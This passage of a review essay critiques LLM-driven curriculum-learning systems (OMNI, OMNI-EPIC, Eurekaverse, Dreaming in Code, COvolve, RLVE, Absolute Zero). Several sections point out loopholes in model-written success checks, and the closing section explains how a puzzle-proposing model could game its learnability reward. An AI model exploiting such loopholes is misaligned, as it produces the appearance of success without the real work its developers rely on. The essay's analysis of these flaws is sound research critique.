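In the AI2-THOR experiment, GPT-4 generates tasks instead of sorting a list of them. The agent moves around a kitchen and can take 13 actions, such as picking up, opening and slicing objects. A task is a sequence of states that the kitchen's objects must reach, so there are infinitely many possible tasks. GPT-4 receives the tasks that the agent does well and those it can't do yet, and proposes three new ones that should be both learnable and interesting. It also writes each one as code that checks for success. Learning progress then determines how often the agent practises each task in the growing collection. The prompt has no worked examples, so the main problem with the other two experiments doesn't apply here.

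A different problem with this comparison is that an agent would probably learn more of GPT-4's tasks than of the random ones, whether or not they were interesting. Both alternatives drew their tasks at random from sequences of up to ten states, after a filter for impossible requirements such as picking up the fridge. One random task that Zhang and colleagues print involves moving a butter knife to the side table, then getting a spatula into a pot and a knife into the microwave. GPT-4's proposals included picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

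No one can test an agent on infinitely many tasks, so the researchers tested each method only on tasks it had sampled itself, which widens the gap between the scores. The score of 13 counts tasks that GPT-4 proposed, while the 2 for learning progress counts tasks from a random generator. This shows that GPT-4 could propose tasks the agent could learn, which is valuable and which random generation mostly failed to do. Showing that its choices were also interesting would require a comparison with a method that proposed equally easy tasks without regard to interest.

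The count also depends on the success checks that GPT-4 wrote, and one of the printed examples is questionable. For the task "Slice the potato with the knife," the code requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be in slices. It doesn't require the agent to hold the knife, so unless the simulator does, an agent could look at the knife, slice the potato without it and pass. Another proposed task asks the agent to "recognize and locate" the coffee machine, but the check only requires the machine to be visible, so an agent that happens to turn towards it succeeds.

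Neither flaw would ruin an agent, and two examples are too few to show how common such flaws were. But both are minor cases of degenerate reward, and they appeared among only three tasks, which were chosen to illustrate the method.

### What the judge didn't have to catch

These experiments mainly test the judge on redundancy, one of the four defects. Learning progress handled the trivial tasks and the 1,023 impossible ones in Crafter, so the results give no evidence that GPT-3 can recognise an unsolvable task. Testing that would have required a condition that used the judge without learning progress, and none of the three did. The impossible tasks were also easier to screen out than real impossible tasks would be, because their success rate was fixed at 0 and so had no noise.

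In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge learning progress in place of the formula. They show the result in a single figure and didn't train an agent on those judgments. The result suggests that the idea is worth trying, but it can't show whether an agent would learn as much from GPT-4's estimates as from the formula. The formula is hard to beat when the system already has accurate success rates for every task. A model's estimate would be more useful for a new task with no record of attempts.

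The Crafter and BabyAI tests didn't include degenerate rewards. The distractors in Crafter were designed to be redundant or impossible, and the researchers didn't deliberately add any tasks with a faulty success check. The judge would have had little chance of finding one, because it was given only the task's name.

The ten runs in each condition also tested the judge less thoroughly than their number suggests, because Zhang and colleagues saved money by storing the models' answers and reusing them whenever the same prompt came up in another run. The confidence intervals therefore include random variation in training but leave out much of the variation that would come from asking the model again. The published code includes processed data from the stored GPT-3 predictions, which makes the training easier to repeat, but anyone who uses those files is testing the same judgments again.

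### Later tests

No published study appears to have rerun these experiments with a newer model as the judge. A rerun on the Crafter repeats wouldn't reveal much, since GPT-3 was already close to the oracle, leaving a better model almost no room to improve. A more useful test would use a task list that mixes many kinds of redundant tasks with tasks that look redundant but teach something, and would leave both out of the worked examples given to the judge.

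Independent work gives some reason for caution about the wider method. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) reimplemented four curriculum methods, including OMNI, in a software library that works with many training programs. They found that popular curriculum methods were far less effective outside the worlds in which researchers had developed them. Their new worlds included NetHack and Neural MMO, both much more complex than Crafter.

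However, the finding applies only partly to the judge. Many of these curricula chose among level seeds, the numbers a game uses to generate its levels, and a seed contains no description for a language model to assess. The result raises more concern about the learnability measures OMNI uses to screen out impossible tasks, because the judge was never tested on screening them out.

The nearest newer test is the Craftax study by Pappalardo and colleagues, described earlier, which asked a language model which goals would help with others. They object that methods like OMNI identify tasks that are valuable individually but don't model how practising one affects the learning of another. Their alternative replaces the two-way verdict with a graded score:

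priority = learning progress × (importance + α × downstream potential)

Importance is how much the task itself matters, and α sets the weight of its benefits for other tasks. To estimate those benefits, the language model links pairs of tasks before training and gives each link a strength between 0 and 1 for how much one task helps with the other. The downstream potential of "collect wood" is the sum of its contributions to every unsolved task it leads to. Each contribution is the unsolved task's importance multiplied by the strengths of the links along the best chain to it, with a discount for longer chains.

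Suppose collecting wood helps with placing a table at strength 0.9, placing a table helps with making a pickaxe at strength 0.8, and each link is discounted by a factor of 0.9. If the pickaxe has an importance of 1, it adds 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58, to the potential of collecting wood. "Collect 7 wood" would presumably have few strong links and so a low potential. But it would keep its own importance, so if every task counts equally, repeats still have some value under this formula, whereas OMNI's multiplier makes them worthless.

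The study tests a different question from OMNI, so it can't confirm or refute the 2023 results. The Craftax system by Mitsides and colleagues differs even more from OMNI. Its model designs new levels to improve the agent's performance in the original game, so there is no fixed list of tasks for a judge to sort.

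## Experiments in which the model also writes the world: OMNI-EPIC

OMNI's experiments used worlds that people had already built, but in OMNI-EPIC a model also writes the world, the reward and the success check, so every task comes with new code that nobody has reviewed. Faldor and colleagues presented the system in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their experiments use a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. It receives a small camera image and the positions and speeds of its joints.

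### One turn of the loop

The archive starts with three task descriptions: cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climb a staircase, and kick a ball into a goal. To propose the next task, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed.

Similarity comes from an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that related texts get similar vectors. The system embeds each task's description together with its code, and compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

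(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks instead of dissimilar ones so that the generator can build on them.

Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, generates the tasks. Its prompt requires each task to be interesting (novel, useful, creative or surprising) and learnable given what the robot can already do. The prompt also rules out mazes and tasks that involve grabbing, carrying or stacking, because the robot can't do those things. The same model then writes the code and repairs it if it doesn't run.

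Next, the system retrieves the ten archived tasks most similar to the new one, and GPT-4o judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The generator's prompt already covers interestingness, but Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for checking again. The generator receives only a small part of the archive, so it can repeat a task that wasn't in its prompt. Evaluating an idea is also often easier for models than coming up with a good one. The researchers compare this step to a scientist who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to see if it is new.

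If the judge accepts the task, the robot trains on it for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. If the robot then fails the success check, the settings allow only one revision of the task. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the generator could get stuck alternating between kinds of task that the judge rejects, but they consider this unlikely because generation is partly random.

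### A generous definition of "interesting"

The judge's prompt states that a new task "can be considered interesting if one of the following is true", and lists five conditions:

- it is novel compared with the old tasks;
- it is creative or surprising;
- it is fun or engaging to watch;
- it is "not too easy for the robot to learn given its current skill set";
- people would consider it useful, and so worth learning.

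A task needs to meet only one of these criteria. Read literally, the list accepts an exact copy of a difficult task, or an impossible task, because neither is too easy. It also accepts a trivial task if it is fun to watch. GPT-4o may have applied the list more strictly, but the wording gives it few grounds for rejecting anything.

The prompt also presents the past tasks as "old tasks", without marking which ones the robot learned. In one training run, task 11 had sent the robot across a row of platforms that slid from side to side above water. Task 14 used the same row of platforms, but they stood still above lava. This would be close to a repeat for a robot that had mastered the moving platforms, but a sensible easier step for one that kept falling off them. The judge accepted task 14, but its prompt didn't show which was the case.

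### Which step should catch which defect

| Defect | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The judge's condition about tasks that are too easy | Nothing, since an immediate success still counts as a success |
| Unsolvable | The generator's instructions about learnable tasks and the robot's abilities | The success check, then one revision, then a record of failure |
| Redundant | The generator's examples, and the judge's comparison with ten similar tasks | Nothing |
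| Degenerately rewarded | Nothing specific, since the judge receives the code but no instruction to look for faults in it | The success check, which the same model wrote |

The loop is best protected against unsolvable tasks, because training gives some evidence of whether a task can be solved. To catch redundant ones, it relies entirely on the two models and on what the system retrieves for them. The embedding reflects a task's wording and scenery as well as the skill it requires. Pushing crates around a warehouse and pushing chairs around a restaurant could take the same skill but have quite different embeddings. If the crate task is new and the archive already contains ten other warehouse tasks, the judge may never receive the restaurant task that it repeats.

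As Faldor and colleagues describe the loop, a revised task goes back to training without being judged again. This is another gap, because simplifying a world can make it trivial or turn it into a copy of an easier task.

### Two hundred rounds without training

Faldor and colleagues lacked the resources to train the robot on a very large number of tasks. To show what the generator can produce, they ran 200 rounds without training and assumed that the robot could complete every task. They left out tasks whose code wouldn't run.

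Later tasks were very different from the three in the original archive. Nothing moved by itself in those first descriptions, but later tasks had sliding platforms, levers, a goalkeeper and a dodgeball arena. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model was reproducing environments from its training data, though they searched online and found no matches. The tasks are good evidence that the generator can keep producing varied descriptions and working code.

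It is harder to tell how many of the tasks were redundant. In one cluster of tasks, the robot fetches something. Faldor and colleagues point out that these tasks differ in setting, number of objects and time limit, which is three minutes in one task and five in another. In OMNI's Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues had defined changes in number as boring. In OMNI-EPIC, such changes count as useful variation, on the grounds that an agent trained on many versions of a task may become more robust. Both positions are reasonable, but they would lead a judge to opposite verdicts on the same task.

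The run can't show whether the judge lets unsolvable tasks through, because success is assumed. Several of the printed examples look unsolvable as described. The generator's instructions exclude lifting and stacking, yet one task has the robot pick up bricks and put them in a bin, another has it carry a ball that is too heavy to push all the way, and a third involves neatly stacked dishes. The code can be easier to satisfy than the description. In the brick task, it counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it and as delivered when the brick touches the bin, so a robot might succeed by pushing.

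Faldor and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate diversity, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. But any such task that the judge accepted went into the archive as a success, and the generator could build on it. If an agent had been trained on the task, a failed attempt could at least have led to that entry being corrected.

### Five short runs with training

The other main experiment consists of five shorter runs in which the robot did train. In the run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, it learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting. (The split between learned and failed is approximate, because people agreed with the success check only 72.7% of the time in a user study.)

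The judge therefore accepted 22 of 23 tasks. The generator may have rarely proposed boring tasks, or the judge may rarely reject anything, and one rejection is too few to tell which. Either way, the judge had little direct effect on this run, since rejecting one task saved only about an hour of training.

The generator did build on earlier successes. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with segments that moved up and down, the generator proposed a bridge with both. The robot learned to cross this one too, starting from the policy for the moving segments. Zhang and colleagues' rule in BabyAI was that a task was boring if it only recombined familiar instructions. Allowing a recombination seems justified here, because an agent in BabyAI can carry out one instruction and then the next, while this robot has to time its jumps across gaps whose edges are moving.

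The generator also adjusted to failures. After the robot failed an obstacle course, the generator produced an easier version, which Faldor and colleagues describe as having fewer obstacles. In the printed code, the number fell only from ten to nine. The larger changes were to arrange the obstacles in a regular grid with wide lanes between them and to let the attempt continue after a collision. These changes probably made the course much easier, but they also gave the robot less incentive to avoid obstacles.

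Learning from failures has a drawback when bad code causes the failure. The robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge, and the later platform-crossing tasks that Faldor and colleagues cite didn't involve pushing anything. They present this as the generator staying within the robot's abilities. That is right if the task was too hard, but if the reward was faulty, the robot could have failed a task it was able to learn. The generator would then avoid a useful kind of task because of one badly written example.

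All five runs began with the same three task descriptions and produced quite different tasks. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that the starting tasks don't heavily influence the system's ability to generate diverse ones. But the experiment can't show how much the starting tasks matter, because they were the same in every run.

### Measuring diversity

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two controls to test whether it helps to keep an archive and to have the models favor interesting tasks. One control has no archive. The other, "learning progress only", omits the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skips the judge.

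OMNI-EPIC measured diversity by cell coverage. It reduced the tasks' embedding vectors to two dimensions with a standard statistical method, divided the resulting map into a grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. Across three runs of each system without training, the full system covered significantly more cells than either control (p < 0.05), and the result held for grids of several sizes.

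The difference may well be real, but three runs are too few to support that p-value. OMNI-EPIC uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups at least as clearly. Six ranked scores can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways. With one score per run, the lowest possible exact p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided one, and that requires the full system to take all of the top three places. The reported value must come either from an approximation intended for larger samples or from counting several scores from the same run.

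In the shorter runs with training, the full system also tended to cover more cells, but the differences weren't always significant. Faldor and colleagues attribute this to the runs being short, since the effect grows over time. That is plausible, but the clearest evidence of greater diversity still comes from runs in which nobody checked whether the tasks could be learned.

Cell coverage also measures text, so a task set in a restaurant can fill a new cell even if it teaches the robot nothing new. A prompt that calls for creative and surprising tasks should produce more varied scenery, so the full system would probably score higher on this measure even if its tasks taught no more skills than the control's.

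The control without an archive was probably easy to beat. Faldor and colleagues set the generator's temperature to 0, so it gives nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. In the full system, the tasks retrieved from the archive change the prompt from round to round. Without them, the generator is likely to keep proposing similar tasks, and the judge has no past tasks to compare them with.

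### Counting progress: ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI

Diverse tasks help only if the robot can learn them. Wang and colleagues had addressed this in Enhanced POET with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new environment counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when it first appears and the system eventually solves it.

Despite its name, ANNECS doesn't directly test whether a task is new in an interesting way. A robot could keep raising the score by learning to kick a ball into slightly different goals. Faldor and colleagues therefore added a third condition, that a foundation model judges the task interesting compared with those already solved, and called the new score ANNECS-OMNI.

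OMNI-EPIC reports five runs of each system with training. The full system scored higher than both controls, again with p below 0.05. With five runs per system, the exact test can produce p-values as low as 0.008, so this result doesn't have the same problem as the diversity result.

The score is partly circular, however. The full system had already discarded any task that GPT-4o considered uninteresting, and the score depends on a foundation model's answer to much the same question. For the full system, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical, so the third condition made no difference. Faldor and colleagues take this to mean that every task the robot learned was interesting. But the two scores would also be identical if the judge accepted redundant tasks and the scoring model made the same mistakes.

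Circularity can't explain the whole advantage, because the full system also beat both controls on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use a model's judgment of what is interesting. According to the success checks, the full system produced more tasks that were suitably difficult and that the robot went on to learn. But the experiment lacks an independent measure of redundancy. ANNECS doesn't measure it, and ANNECS-OMNI relies on the same kind of judgment that the experiment was supposed to test. The researchers could have asked people to rate a sample of the accepted tasks, or tested whether policies for earlier tasks already solved the new ones.

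Faldor and colleagues also emphasise that ANNECS-OMNI kept rising for as long as they could afford to run the system, and call this a new high watermark for the field. ANNECS-OMNI is a running total and can never fall, so what matters is whether its growth slows. It didn't stagnate, but each run had only about 25 tasks, which is probably too few for a generator to run out of new ones.

### The judge was never tested alone

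The "learning progress only" control removes both the interest criteria from the generator's prompt and the judge from the loop. This is a fair test of Faldor and colleagues' claim that a model's sense of what is interesting improves the system as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the judge.

Testing that would require four versions of the system:

| | With the judge | Without the judge |
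|---|---|---|
| **Generator prompted for interesting tasks** | Full system, tested | Not tested |
| **Generator not prompted for interesting tasks** | Not tested | "Learning progress only", tested |

The top right version is the most important one. If it did as well as the full system, the judge would be adding little, and the gains would come mostly from the prompt. This is quite likely for short runs, since the judge rejected only one of 23 tasks in the run described above, which can hardly have changed the results much. The judge could matter more in long runs, where a large archive gives the generator more opportunities to repeat itself.

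The version at the bottom left would be a harder test of the judge, because the generator wouldn't be aimed at producing interesting tasks. It would also show whether the judge can find redundant tasks when there are plenty of them.

### Removing other parts of the loop

Faldor and colleagues tried several smaller changes, one of which gives more direct evidence about the judge. The table shows how many tasks the robot learned. They appear to have run each changed version only once, and they compare it with the run that produced 16 successes.

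| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Examples chosen at random from the archive, instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No mention of learnability in the generator's prompt | 0 |

These gaps are large, although single runs can mislead. Without examples of failed tasks, the generator kept proposing tasks similar to ones the robot had already failed. Faldor and colleagues attribute those earlier failures to unsuitable rewards or badly configured worlds, which supports the idea that bad code caused some of the failures in the archive.

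For the version in the last row, the researchers omitted learnability from the prompt but also added a request for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains". Some of the tasks may therefore have been harder because of that request rather than the omission.

The result is still evidence about the judge. Faldor and colleagues kept the other settings the same, so every task the robot trained on had passed the judge, and the robot learned none of them. Some of those tasks may have been learnable with more training or better code. Even so, the judge evidently didn't screen out tasks that were too hard for the robot, as one would expect from a prompt that names only excessive ease as a problem. Learning progress did this screening in OMNI, but OMNI-EPIC leaves it to the generator before training and to the success check afterwards.

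Another experiment tested whether learning earlier tasks helps with later ones. The robot attempted the same generated tasks starting either from an earlier policy or from scratch, with two million steps per task in both cases. The median success rate was 63.2% with an earlier policy (confidence interval 42.1–69.5%) and 36.8% from scratch (31.6–53.7%). The intervals overlap, but the difference suggests that the robot learned reusable skills from at least some of the accepted tasks.

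The proportion of tasks learned also fell as the runs went on, while the gap between the two conditions widened. Faldor and colleagues conclude that the tasks were getting harder. The widening gap supports their explanation. More broken tasks could also lower the success rate, but the robot would fail those in both conditions. The gap doesn't show that the judge chose the tasks well, because both conditions used tasks the judge had already accepted.

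### One specialist for every task

OMNI trains one agent on many tasks, whereas OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for each task, starting from a copy of an earlier specialist. Faldor and colleagues say they provide no evidence about how well these agents generalise to other tasks, because that wasn't the aim of the paper.

This changes the effect of a false acceptance. In OMNI, redundant tasks took practice time away from useful ones, so the agent learned less. In OMNI-EPIC, a redundant task wastes about an hour of computing but doesn't make any existing specialist worse. It may even raise the count of learned tasks, since the robot can start from a policy that already does nearly the same thing. Counting successful specialists is therefore a poor way to detect redundancy.

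It also weakens the argument that small variations in colour or layout make an agent more robust. A specialist that practises in one world and then passes on a copy of its policy for use in the next does not need to stay good at the first.

Faldor and colleagues reply that earlier research has produced general agents by training large models on diverse enough tasks, and that the hard part is generating those tasks in a useful order. They argue that OMNI-EPIC does this, so training a general agent on its tasks should be feasible, though their academic lab lacked the resources to try. They did train a four-legged robot on some generated tasks, again with a separate policy for each, which suggests that the method isn't limited to R2D2. No one has yet tested whether a single agent would learn more from tasks the judge accepted than from the generator's unfiltered output.

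## Experiments in which the learner's results steer the generator: Eurekaverse and later systems

OMNI-EPIC's generator receives only the robot's pass or fail result on each past task. The five systems described here use more detailed results, such as how many goals the agent reached or how often it succeeded, to decide which tasks come next. None of them uses a foundation model to judge whether a task is interesting.

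### Eurekaverse: obstacle courses rewritten from a robot's results

Liang and colleagues built Eurekaverse to teach parkour to a four-legged robot. GPT-4o writes the obstacle courses as Python functions. Each function sets the ground height at every point of a 12 by 4 metre grid and places eight goals for the robot to reach in order. It also takes a difficulty setting from 0 to 1 that might widen the gaps or raise the platforms, so one function produces a range of courses.

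Training runs in five rounds:

1. Eight policies train in parallel, each on its own set of ten courses.
2. The system tests all eight on every course generated so far and picks the best one.
3. GPT-4o rewrites each of the winner's courses eight times, which gives the next eight training runs a new set each.
4. The next eight policies start as copies of the winner. (To allow for mistakes in the choice, each has a 25% chance of starting from the runner-up instead.)

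The whole process takes about a day on eight graphics processors, plus roughly $15 in fees for GPT-4o.

When GPT-4o rewrites a course, its prompt includes the robot's results on that course before and after training. They cover the goals reached, the parts of the reward, the length of the attempts, and how often a foot landed too close to an edge. The prompt then gives a rule:

- if the robot reached more than 80% of the goals, make the course harder;
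- if it reached fewer than 20%, make it easier;
- otherwise, keep the difficulty and change the obstacles.

Eurekaverse corrects courses using a band similar to the one POET used to discard them. But GPT-4o still has to predict how hard each revised course will be, because Eurekaverse doesn't test a policy on the course before training on it.

Fixed checks remove some of the bad courses. The code has to run, the ground has to stay below 3 metres, and the height difference between goals has to stay below 0.8 metres, which is twice the robot's standing height. More than half of the courses passed. Common errors included heights in the wrong units and calls to functions that GPT-4o had never written. Neither height limit restricts gap width, so two platforms of equal height would pass even if they were 3 metres apart.

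Liang and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's courses, described as a series of ramps to climb and descend. Its code has two mistakes. At the hardest setting, the seven ramps need about 21 metres, but the grid has only 10 metres after the starting area, so the code would crash. The downward ramps also start at ground level instead of at the top of the previous ramp, so the robot would meet a sudden drop where the description has a slope. Running the code at the hardest setting reveals the first mistake, but the second produces a working course that trains a slightly different skill from the one described.

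### What replaces the judge of interestingness

Eurekaverse lets GPT-4o propose only parkour courses, so people did part of a judge's work in advance by choosing the type of task. GPT-4o also doesn't write the reward, which is the same on every course.

To encourage novelty, the prompt includes short descriptions of the courses the robot has already trained on and an instruction to generate something different. No later step checks whether GPT-4o's new courses differ from the earlier ones.

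Eurekaverse determines which courses are useful by comparing the eight policies. GPT-4o builds on a set of courses only if the policy trained on them did well across all the courses generated so far. This measures how much practice on some tasks helps with others, which learning progress leaves out. However, the comparison judges ten courses together, so GPT-4o rewrites any redundant course in a winning set along with the good ones.

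Using the system's own courses as the test is also risky. If GPT-4o wrote far too many ramps, skill on ramps would count for more in choosing the winner. The winner would then probably be a policy that had trained on many ramps, and the next round might contain even more of them. Liang and colleagues needed a separate set of test courses to check the choice of winner. The policy that won on the generated courses was usually also the best on the separate set, which is reassuring for parkour.

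### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The separate test set had 20 courses, each with ten levels of difficulty, and GPT-4o received no information about them. On average, policies from Eurekaverse reached nearly two more of the eight goals than policies trained on human-designed courses from an earlier parkour project. The Eurekaverse policies did almost as well as policies trained directly on the test courses. Policies trained on randomly placed boxes and ramps didn't improve on the test courses.

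The human-designed set contained relatively few distinct courses, and policies trained on it learned quickly and then stopped improving. Eurekaverse's advantage might therefore have come from variety alone. Liang and colleagues tested this and other explanations with reduced versions of the system, all of which did worse than the full one:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| No feedback | GPT-4o always made the courses harder, without seeing the robot's results |
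| Diversity only | GPT-4o wrote each course to differ from earlier ones, without adapting to the robot |
| Initial courses only | The policy trained on the first round's courses throughout |
| Final courses only | The policy trained on the last round's courses from the start |

The diversity-only result is good evidence that variety alone wasn't enough. It doesn't show that a model of interestingness would fail, because such a model is also supposed to account for what the agent has already learned.

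Without feedback, the policies improved at first and then got worse as the courses became too hard. This version removed the statistics and also replaced the 80% and 20% rule with a demand for harder courses. The result shows that constantly raising the difficulty is a mistake, but it doesn't show how detailed the feedback must be, since the percentage of goals reached might have been enough.

The trials on a real robot are especially useful because GPT-4o did not help design them. With the policy trained on generated courses, the robot jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, climbed boxes more than 50 cm high and walked up a 30-degree ramp. In ten trials at each difficulty, it generally did better than with the policy trained on human-designed courses. The ramp comparison is incomplete because the policy trained on human-designed courses damaged the robot and the researchers stopped its remaining trials.

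An earlier version of Eurekaverse also brought back old courses, favouring those with the most learning progress. This improved the results until Liang and colleagues changed how robots move between difficulty settings during training. Under the new rule, a robot moves to a harder setting after reaching 80% of the goals and to an easier one if it reaches fewer than 40%. Otherwise it usually stays where it is but sometimes drops to a random easier setting. With robots spread over more settings, bringing back old courses no longer helped, so the researchers removed the step.

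They think both methods worked by keeping the policy from getting stuck on a malformed or overly difficult course. If so, an adjustable difficulty setting could do the same thing more simply than learning progress. But this requires every task to have such a setting, and most tasks in a system like OMNI-EPIC don't.

### Dreaming in Code: measuring against a fixed game

Eurekaverse chooses what to build on by testing policies on its own courses. Mitsides and colleagues could use the original game of Craftax as an outside reference, because their generated levels are meant to prepare an agent for it. A fifth of all training takes place in that game.

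The system can build a new level from an existing one if the agent succeeds in at least half of its attempts at the existing level and in fewer than a quarter of its attempts at each level already derived from it. The second condition makes the generator move on to other branches once the agent succeeds at least a quarter of the time on one derived level. The system picks among eligible levels with probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it prefers levels the agent hasn't fully mastered.

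The generator is Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model. Its prompt contains the chosen level, the agent's results on that level, and the agent's success rate on each achievement in the original game. The prompt also includes an instruction not to create levels for skills the agent is already good at in the original game, even if it looked weak at them in a generated level. This instruction offers some protection against redundant levels without relying on human taste, though the generator could ignore it.

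After two billion steps, the agent trained with Dreaming in Code had an average return of 48.55 in the original game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training without a curriculum. The three other curriculum methods chose only among random seeds, which changed the map but not the rules or starting equipment, while Dreaming in Code could change all three. Its agent made iron armour in 47% of attempts, against 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which agents trained by the other methods never did.

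Mitsides and colleagues also tested reduced versions of their system:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Starting levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Generator with 80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 45.88 |
| Generator with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Generator sets the goal but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Generator receives neither a starting level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

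In the last version, training on generated levels worked no better than ordinary training. Some connection to the learner was evidently necessary, but this version also gave the generator no earlier level to build on, which may explain part of the loss. Choosing the starting levels at random had a small effect on the average return but a large one on the hardest skills, such as fighting gnome warriors, where the success rate fell from 14.7% to 0.6%.

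The agent's average success rate on the levels stayed near 0.5 throughout training. Mitsides and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty suited the agent, which is plausible given the final results, but an even mix of trivial and unsolvable levels would have the same average. They also acknowledge that selecting levels by p(1 − p) can keep choosing a level whose outcome depends on chance, and they suggest adding learning progress.

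Every method in the comparison trained for the same number of steps, but Dreaming in Code took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for ordinary training on the same hardware. Only 1.9 of those hours were spent waiting for the language model. Preparing the constantly changing code for fast execution took 14.4 hours, and training on a mixture of different levels was also slower.

### COvolve: choosing the environment the agent does worst on

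*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) generates several new environments and keeps the one on which the current agent does worst, rather than aiming for a middling success rate. GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the agent's policies, which are Python programs instead of neural networks. The environments are mazes with keys and locked doors, obstacle fields, and a simulated city for driving.

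After each new environment, GPT-5.2 writes several new policies, and the system keeps the one that does best there. It then runs every stored policy in every stored environment, 100 times per pair, and works out how often to use each policy so that the lowest success rate in any environment is as high as possible:

maximise over w: min over environments j of Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the probability of using policy i, and Mᵢⱼ is its success rate in environment j. Suppose an older policy always solves an old maze but solves a new one only 20% of the time, while a newer policy solves the old maze 40% of the time and the new one 80%. Using the older policy a third of the time and the newer one otherwise gives a 60% success rate in both mazes, which raises the lowest success rate from the newer policy's 40%. The next environment is the candidate on which this mixture succeeds least often.

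This rule protects against redundancy better than a success band does. If a new maze is just an old one in another colour, some stored policy can probably solve it, so it's unlikely to have the lowest success rate. But the rule could still accept a larger maze with one more locked door every time, much as "collect seven balls" follows "collect six balls".

However, the rule favours unsolvable environments, as the adversary in Dennis and colleagues' mazes did, so Sygkounas and colleagues wrote checks by hand. For mazes, a search program looks for a feasible route past the locked doors. For obstacle fields, a similar program looks for a path wide enough for the agent. For driving, the prompt bans buses and trucks and requires that some safe strategy exist, but this is a weaker check than finding one.

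The policy mixture and the newest policy alone both succeeded in every attempt at three kinds of standard maze that were new to them. These mazes were much easier than the generated ones, so they couldn't show whether the mixture helped. In an unfamiliar town, the mixture completed 71% of drives, compared with 62% for the newest policy, but these figures come from only two runs.

There is better evidence that the sequence of environments mattered. GPT-5.2 consistently failed when it wrote a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain, even with repeated revisions. Sygkounas and colleagues also claim that systems like Eurekaverse forget old skills because they keep only the latest policy. Their comparison supports this for their own stripped-down version, which ignores old environments when choosing a policy. But Eurekaverse tests its policies on courses from every earlier round,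 so it should forget less.

### RLVE: an adjustable difficulty level for each environment

Hand-written checks can also control difficulty if people build the environments for that purpose. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on 400 hand-built environments, each of which generates unlimited problems and checks the answers with a program. In one environment, the model has to sort a list of numbers, and the list is longer at higher levels.

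Every environment starts at its easiest level. Once the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current top level, over a minimum number of attempts, the top level rises by one. The easiest levels drop out when the range becomes too wide. No foundation model judges the problems.

Zeng and colleagues compared this adaptive system with fixed ranges of difficulty. In a narrow, easy range, the model eventually solved everything and stopped learning. A wide range wasted many attempts on unsuitable problems. Across 256 environments, the adaptive system did better than a fixed range of 0 to 20 for all four models tested, even though that range covered every level the adaptive system used. After 400 training steps, the top level varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single setting would have suited them all.

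Zeng and colleagues' main result is less informative about adaptive difficulty, because their method also supplied new kinds of problems, which help in themselves. Training on all 400 environments raised a model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training added 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. In a separate experiment, training on more environments improved results on environments the model hadn't seen.

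The method depends on people ordering the levels correctly. Zeng and colleagues designed each environment so that anyone who can solve its harder problems can also solve its easier ones. They also tried having language models build environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. The difficulties included ambiguous instructions, invalid or repetitive problems, and checking programs that couldn't handle the variety of answers. They decided it was worth building all 400 environments by hand.

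### Absolute Zero: rewarding the generator for learnability

In the systems described so far, the generator's weights stay fixed and the learner's results reach it through a prompt, if at all. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the generator on those results. One language model both proposes programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle gives two of a program, its input and its output, and the model must work out the third. Python runs each proposed program to check that it works and to produce the correct output.

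The model attempts each puzzle several times. If r is the fraction of correct attempts, the reward for having proposed the puzzle is

- 0, if r is 0 or 1;
- 1 − r, otherwise.

Trivial and unsolvable puzzles therefore earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty, but it favours harder puzzles than p(1 − p) does. If the true chance of success is p and the model makes n independent attempts, the average reward is

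(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the best puzzle is one that the model solves about 6% of the time.

This is the strong optimisation that Zhang and colleagues warned about, except that the target is a measured success rate instead of a judge's opinion. Zhao and colleagues argue that feedback from running code is harder to exploit than a learned judge. That seems right for the answers, since Python computes them, but the reward for proposing puzzles is easier to exploit. For example, the model could write a program that is too complicated to follow but can only output "yes" or "no". It could then guess correctly half the time and earn about 0.5 for the puzzle every round without learning anything. The prompt asks for puzzles that differ from a few past examples, but the reward formula doesn't include novelty.

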